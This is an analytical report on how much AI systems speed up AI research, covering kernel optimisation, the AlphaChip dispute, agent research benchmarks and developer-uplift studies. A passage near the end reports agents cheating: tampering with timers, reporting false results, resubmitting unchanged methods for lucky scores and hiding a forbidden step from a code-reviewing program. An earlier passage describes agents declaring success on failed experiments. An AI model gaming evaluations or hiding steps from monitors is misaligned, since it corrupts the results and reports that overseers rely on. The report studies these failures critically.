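These results show that AlphaEvolve is useful for many kinds of program, but most of the gains are hard to translate into AI progress. For example, writing less data to a database doesn't reduce the cost of training Gemini by the same percentage. The update gave no new figure for recovered compute or Gemini's training time. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) had repeated the original figures in December 2025 without new measurements.

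### OpenAI's kernels

OpenAI has reported larger savings in the cost of running its models. According to its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, rewrote the kernels used to serve users. This and the model's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the guesses are right, the main model produces several tokens in the time it normally needs for one. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. Token generation became over 15% more efficient.

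GPT-5.6 Sol worked more independently than AlphaEvolve does within its loop, because it ran experiments and dealt with faults as well as proposing code. OpenAI didn't explain how much its engineers contributed, though it did invest in tools for checking that the new kernels were correct. The 15% and 20% gains may also overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.

In September 2026 the newsletter Turing Post analysed this work after interviewing two of the OpenAI engineers involved. The models had become good enough at writing kernels that some automatic decisions by their programming tools were hindering them, so engineers are giving models more direct control through Gluon, a lower-level programming language. But faster code can leave a model's parameters unchanged, so a claim that the model has become more capable needs separate evidence.

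### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's use of AI to lay out chips began earlier and has been much more controversial. Designers position large blocks, such as memory arrays, then fit many smaller components around them. The arrangement affects a chip's speed, size and power use. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, although it needs a lot of trial and error.

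AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time on a grid, then receives a score based on wire length, density and congestion. These measures are quick to calculate and stand in for the quality of the finished chip. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers claimed that in under six hours it could produce layouts as good as or better than human-designed ones on all key measures.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real chips. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the TPU v5e has 10 of these layouts, the TPU v5p has 15 and the next generation, Trillium, has 25. They also report that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each generation.

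Critics doubted that Google's AI chip-layout method was better than older methods. A 2022 study inside Google, co-written by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, favoured simulated annealing, which tries random changes and at first accepts some that make the layout worse, to avoid settling too early on a mediocre design. An internal committee found that the study's data didn't support its conclusions, and Google declined to publish it. In 2023 a team led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng also found annealing competitive, and Markov later published a critical review of the evidence.

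Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's team had not run AlphaChip properly. The team had skipped pre-training on other chip blocks, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and stopped some runs too early. Its test designs also used older 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's were below 7 nanometres. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it could produce in six hours with pre-training.

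They also accused Markov of not disclosing that he had co-written the internal study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated the original paper and, by their account, found little to correct. It published an addendum in September 2024.

The critics then repeated their tests to meet these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. They also added 7-nanometre designs, used 256 collection processes and allowed up to twice the recommended training. They still used half as many GPUs as the *Nature* paper, but argued from Google's documentation that this would slow training without making the layouts worse.

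Simulated annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own measure in six of nine cases, and versions of AlphaChip did in the other three. Annealing also beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on wire length in seven cases, though AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal delays in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial tool fewer than three. The commercial tool's layout needed 30% less wire than AlphaChip's.

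This answers most of Google's technical objections, but outsiders still can't repeat the original experiment. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks for the main results in *Nature*, and neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues cite a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining cases tied. The tools' licences prevent Google from publishing the comparison.

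Google has repeatedly used AlphaChip's layouts in chips that much of its business depends on, which shows that the layouts are good enough for those chips, but not that they are better than today's best alternatives would have produced. The public tests give reason to doubt that they are.

### What deployment proves

Deployment is still strong evidence that a change works. Google would soon notice if a faulty scheduling rule disrupted its data centres, and has little reason to keep one that doesn't help. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the 0.7%, the 1% and OpenAI's 20% are the companies' own figures, and neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. It is also unclear how much of each gain human engineers would have found with the same time and compute.

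Published accounts mostly leave out failures. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematics problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them, beat it in about 20% and fell short in roughly 5%. They also describe four successful engineering projects, but don't say how many others they tried. Benchmarks of code speed-up can fill part of this gap because they record every attempt.

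Google also hasn't published how much compute it used in the searches behind its deployed programs. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single program, so testing 1,000 programs at that rate would take 100,000 compute-hours. Google may save that much compute quickly if the resulting program runs on all its machines.

Using AlphaEvolve can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it towards valid solutions. Optimising kernels probably takes less of this work, since speed is easy to measure. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, but doesn't say whether those days include the time spent writing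 the evaluator.

### From a faster kernel to faster progress

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when a part that takes a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

AlphaEvolve made the Gemini kernel 1.23 times faster, which cut the kernel's running time by 19% (1 − 1/1.23). Training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5% of it (0.01 / 0.19). Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel instant, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. This estimate is rough because Google rounded its figures. If the true saving in training time was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%.

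AlphaEvolve can also speed up other kernels, so the training time it could save isn't limited to 5%. If ten kernels each took 5% of training time and each became 1.23 times faster, training time would fall by about 9%. But the ceiling on chip speed that Cunningham and colleagues described would still limit these gains.

The gains can also be compared with the yearly trends that Cunningham and colleagues used, in which the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency triples. Recovering 0.7% of compute equals ln(1.007) / ln(3.3) = 0.006 years of chip growth, or about two days. The table applies the same method to the other gains, with lower serving costs treated as equivalent to more chips.

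| Reported gain | Compared with | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of Google's compute recovered | Stock of AI chips | 2 days |
| 1% less training time for Gemini | Algorithmic efficiency | 3 days |
| 15% more efficient token generation at OpenAI | Stock of AI chips | 6 weeks |
| 20% lower serving costs at OpenAI | Stock of AI chips | 10 weeks |

Google would need about 109 separate 1% savings a year, or about two a week, to match a threefold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency. A single kernel looks minor by comparison, although much of ordinary progress may also consist of small improvements. The efficiency trends may already include some help from AI, so these gains don't necessarily add to them. OpenAI's larger figures apply only to running models, not training them.

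Cheaper serving still feeds back into research most directly, because the AI agents that write code and run experiments also use inference compute. If running them costs 20% less, the same budget pays for 25% more work. But this gain happens only once, and it speeds up research only to the extent that a shortage of agents was holding it back.

AlphaEvolve may also have a feedback loop. Novikov and colleagues found that it performed better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini should help it find better programs. A 1% cut in training time makes Gemini cheaper to train, but not more capable unless Google spends the savings on more training. Doing so would add about 0.07 points to Gemini's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the relationship between compute and capability that Cunningham and colleagues used. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is one point.

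## Tests of AI agents on machine-learning research tasks

AlphaEvolve proposes code inside a loop that engineers have set up. An AI agent has more freedom because it can plan its work, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. Tests of agents can compare them with people on the same task and count their failures, which companies seldom do for systems in use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing tests by who judges the result. Most tests use a program to score the agent's work against a fixed target, and a few use human reviewers.

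### Fixed goals with automatic scores

In the least demanding tests, an agent has to repeat research that people have already done. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

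Anthropic warns against treating the 52x figure as a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The rise from 3x to 52x on the same task is more informative. The human figure covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude worked or what its experiments cost.

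In July 2026 METR tested AI agents on code that people had already optimised, and counted the costs. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR's agents started from the code that set a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR allowed each run up to $10,000 of model use and GPU time over five days.

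METR calculated an *expenditure horizon* for each model, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. METR settled on 16 hours of work for each 1% saved, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

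When METR re-ran the agents' solutions, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, a gain that would have cost about $3,750 in human labour at METR's rate. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain. Some of the rest came from stopping as soon as the error reached the target, which does more to suit the contest's rules than to improve training.

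The horizons depend heavily on the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain. Its estimate leaves out background thinking and the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some records, so the true cost may be higher.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% saving | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

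Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and METR's 1.5% speed-up were both measured on training code. The models and budgets differed, but the starting point probably explains most of the gap, since contributors had made METR's code more than 30 times faster before the agents worked on it.

### Why a second run doesn't double the gain

If an agent is cheaper than a person for the first $1,000 of work, a company could apparently keep running it and never need the person. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly from the whole tree. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. Then

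apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the robot and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and one run picks 90% of those, or 36% of the total. A second run at the same cost picks 90% of the low apples that are left, which adds only 3.6 percentage points, and further runs can never take the total above 40%.

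A company should therefore spend on agents first, then switch to people once the next dollar would produce more progress if spent on them. In this model, a new generation of agents causes a jump in progress, after which people continue at their previous pace. Cunningham and Shetty put the jump available in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so their estimate is rough.

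Examples from two projects suggest that agents mostly find shallow improvements. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. The changes that helped included adjusting AdamW's constants and even changing the random seed. In the NanoGPT contest, two AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9% by using faster library calls and merging two GPU operations. Muon, a human-designed optimiser from the same contest, cut it by 21%.

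The comparison with Muon is a little unfair to the agents, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when the code still took half an hour to run and large savings were easier to find. The six later human records in METR's interviews saved an average of 1.6% each, which is much closer to the agents' savings.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider a recursive version, in which the apples picked so far make the next robot taller. Growth then sustains itself without further human work only if

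β × f(λ) > 1

where β is the height gained per apple and f(λ) is the density of apples at the robot's current reach. If a slightly taller robot finds many new apples, it grows again, but if the next branches are nearly bare, it stops. The condition resembles the earlier ones for self-sustaining acceleration, except that it depends on which discoveries remain as well as how many. Nobody has measured that density. Cunningham and Shetty expect it to be low for pre-training, where checking an idea at scale is slow and expensive, and higher for prompts and agents' tools.

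The model leaves out people working with agents, although most developers use agents this way. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy work for agents, but in practice they often do.

### Agents that edit their own program

An agent is a language model plus a program that supplies its tools, instructions and working methods. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which agents rewrite that program. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks.

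The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring versions mattered because the best agent descended from two that had scored below their own parents.

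The agents' share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making every change. The gains in that search came early and then tapered off. This is some evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better, a claim that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found researchers seldom test. The comparison falls short of their clean test because the two searches were soon working on different agents.

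Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications, and its parameters never changed. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. Much of the gain probably came from fixing the original program, which left much of the models' ability unused. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original agent, it solved only 19% of SWE-bench tasks, no more than the older model had. In the final agent it solved 59.5%. A developer can recover that unused ability only once, but the result also shows that a better program can carry over to the next model.

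Later systems vary the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. AIDE2, which Kirgis and colleagues list, comes closer to AI research by improving the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. These systems too change the program around the model, not the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains the model, but leave this for future work because it would take far more computation.

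### Open projects with a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

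The score is the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which let the agents try many methods and keep what worked. The agents also had more time. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, they spent about 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' total.

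Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and following harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read earlier results, wrote up its method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

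The score is the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, so a method scores zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

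For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the researchers earned $150.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. The experiment mainly shows that being able to try again easily is valuable.

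In another 30 runs, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That conclusion may apply only to problems of this sort, because a poor starting idea wastes little time when every half-hour of training produces a new score.

### Open questions judged by people

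Many research questions have no score. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn each of four machine-learning ideas into a finished paper with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, while Claude models wrote the code and the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks doesn't work. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

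The first failures were in engineering. When a long training run timed out, the agent treated the delay as a bug and replaced the planned method with a simpler one, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. In another case, the agents tested a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its established level. They also declared success when results had plainly failed. SoundnessBench found similar optimism in models' judgements of research proposals. People still reviewed the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down the claims in the paper.

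Acceptance by a conference is weak evidence of good research. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised a "shadow evaluation". They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and had the original authors grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

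Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But the authors gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both finished hours before the six-day limit with more than half of the model budget unspent, so the time limit doesn't explain the result.

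Kirgis and colleagues instructed the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, so the models evidently found it easier to recognise a flaw than to decide what to do about it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample. The researchers also knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. They argue that the papers were bad enough for this not to matter, and have released material so that other experts can check.

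Trehan and Chopra's agents, which used 2025 models, often failed to build what they had planned, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents built everything but failed because of poor judgement. The studies used different projects, and only six in total, but the contrast is consistent with the rapid progress on tasks that are scored automatically.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement on a smaller scale. It searched sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It then gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than what the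 researcher had done.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These rates overstate the models' ability, because the set includes only moments where the person chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' proposals beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

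A rough calculation shows how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose researchers choose badly at a fraction p of their decisions and the two win rates hold everywhere. The model then has the better proposal at a fraction 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of all decisions. This exceeds one half only if researchers choose badly at more than about 68% of their decisions. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can tell when to take its advice.

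The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either score alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments. However, the Claude judge may be biased towards the kind of step that newer Claude models propose. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone has already chosen.

### From a high score to a better successor model

To build a better successor, a developer needs discoveries that hold up in a full-sized model, and Anthropic's supervision study shows that discoveries from small experiments may not. Small experiments can still matter a great deal. The Muon optimizer, for example, went from a contest for tiny models to Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But finding out which small discoveries will scale takes experimental compute, even if the ideas were easy to produce.

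The tasks in these tests also suit agents unusually well, because researchers need problems with quick feedback and a clear measure of success to run the tests at all. Good results may therefore reflect only the narrow capability that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from broad capability. Agents can also do well on some tests by recalling existing solutions. When METR started agents from a NanoGPT record of November 2024, one said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas that people had contributed after that record. METR didn't count those runs as evidence.

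Agents also cheat. In early versions of its test, METR found them trying to interfere with the timer and report false results, so it moved the timing and scoring into files the agents could not edit. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent sessions and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. Undetected cheating makes test results misleading, and if a developer uses agents to build its next model, the flawed work could end up in that model.

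In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model. This was their closest test to an AI training its successor. The agent used only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten behaviours. The published training recipes of open-weight models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data for this stage, although they target much more than these ten behaviours. The agent did part of the work of finishing a frontier model, but the training targeted the model's conduct, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it made the model a better researcher.

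## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up developers and researchers

Most developers use agents alongside people rather than alone, so the relevant measure is uplift, or how much AI speeds people up. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers have run trials, examined records of finished work and asked people for their own estimates. METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates of their uplift with a trial of the same people, and the estimates and trial results differed on whether AI helped at all.

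### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes that study, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

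Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Defining the tasks before the draw was important because AI can make code longer, or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces, without getting more done.

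Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so their error was specific to how AI affected their speed.

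Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but they used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, for which the models had probably seen many examples in training. Both results could be true if AI helped most with new code and least where the programmer was already an expert. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings or later models.

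The tools have changed so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant today, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

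METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI shortens eight of them by 5% and the other two by 80%. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds from the trial the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

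The trial had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

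A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 6% to about 20%. The author chose assumptions to favour a high figure and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

Selection may also have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The true slowdown may therefore have been smaller than 19%, at least for that participant.

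### What people report about themselves

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work the person produced with AI. One of the value questions was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median for speed was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

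How much AI speeds up people's tasks can differ from how much it speeds up their research, because AI changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, so AI made the researcher 3.9 times as fast at them. But the researcher would never have built the website by hand, and it may add little to the research.

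METR also has doubts about the value estimates. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

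Another reason for caution is that the respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 times in March 2025, which is close to an estimate that METR's first trial found to be wrong. The programmers in that trial, which was under way that month, thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. That would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were slower. The two groups did different work, so the survey respondents may have been right about themselves.

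The highest prominent estimate comes from Anthropic, which in March 2026 asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with their output without any AI models. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model.

Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases and METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks, which they chose partly because AI is good at them.

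METR's first trial doesn't show how much lower the true figure is. A fourfold uplift means doing the work in 25% of the usual time. The programmers in the trial believed they took 80% of their usual time but actually took 119%, about 1.5 times as long as they thought. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same proportion, their true uplift would be about 2.7 times. If they misjudged it by the same 39 percentage points, they would need 64% of the usual time and their uplift would be about 1.6 times. Both corrections assume that people misjudge the 2026 models as badly as the programmers misjudged the early-2025 ones.

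### Output in a company and on GitHub

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of finished work, which don't depend on anyone's memory. It studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

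The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with use, so a short trial could miss most of the gain.

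The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so the developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting up their work. But they chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter statistical methods put the gain at only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

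AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, which took place entirely in mature projects. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

A pull request is only an intermediate step towards a software release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from the first line of code to the published release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer,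 and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which makes the two strong complements. If both start at 1 and have equal weight, the output of a stage is

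output = (0.5 × input⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the input while human effort stays at 1 raises output by 21%. An unlimited input would raise it by only 26%. Pull requests rose more than this because agents also help with the later stages.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies use internally, which includes most of what an AI developer writes for its own research.

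### Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

Code review is the clearest example of a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

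Anthropic reports that human code review has also become a bottleneck there as its staff produce more code, most of it written by Claude. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

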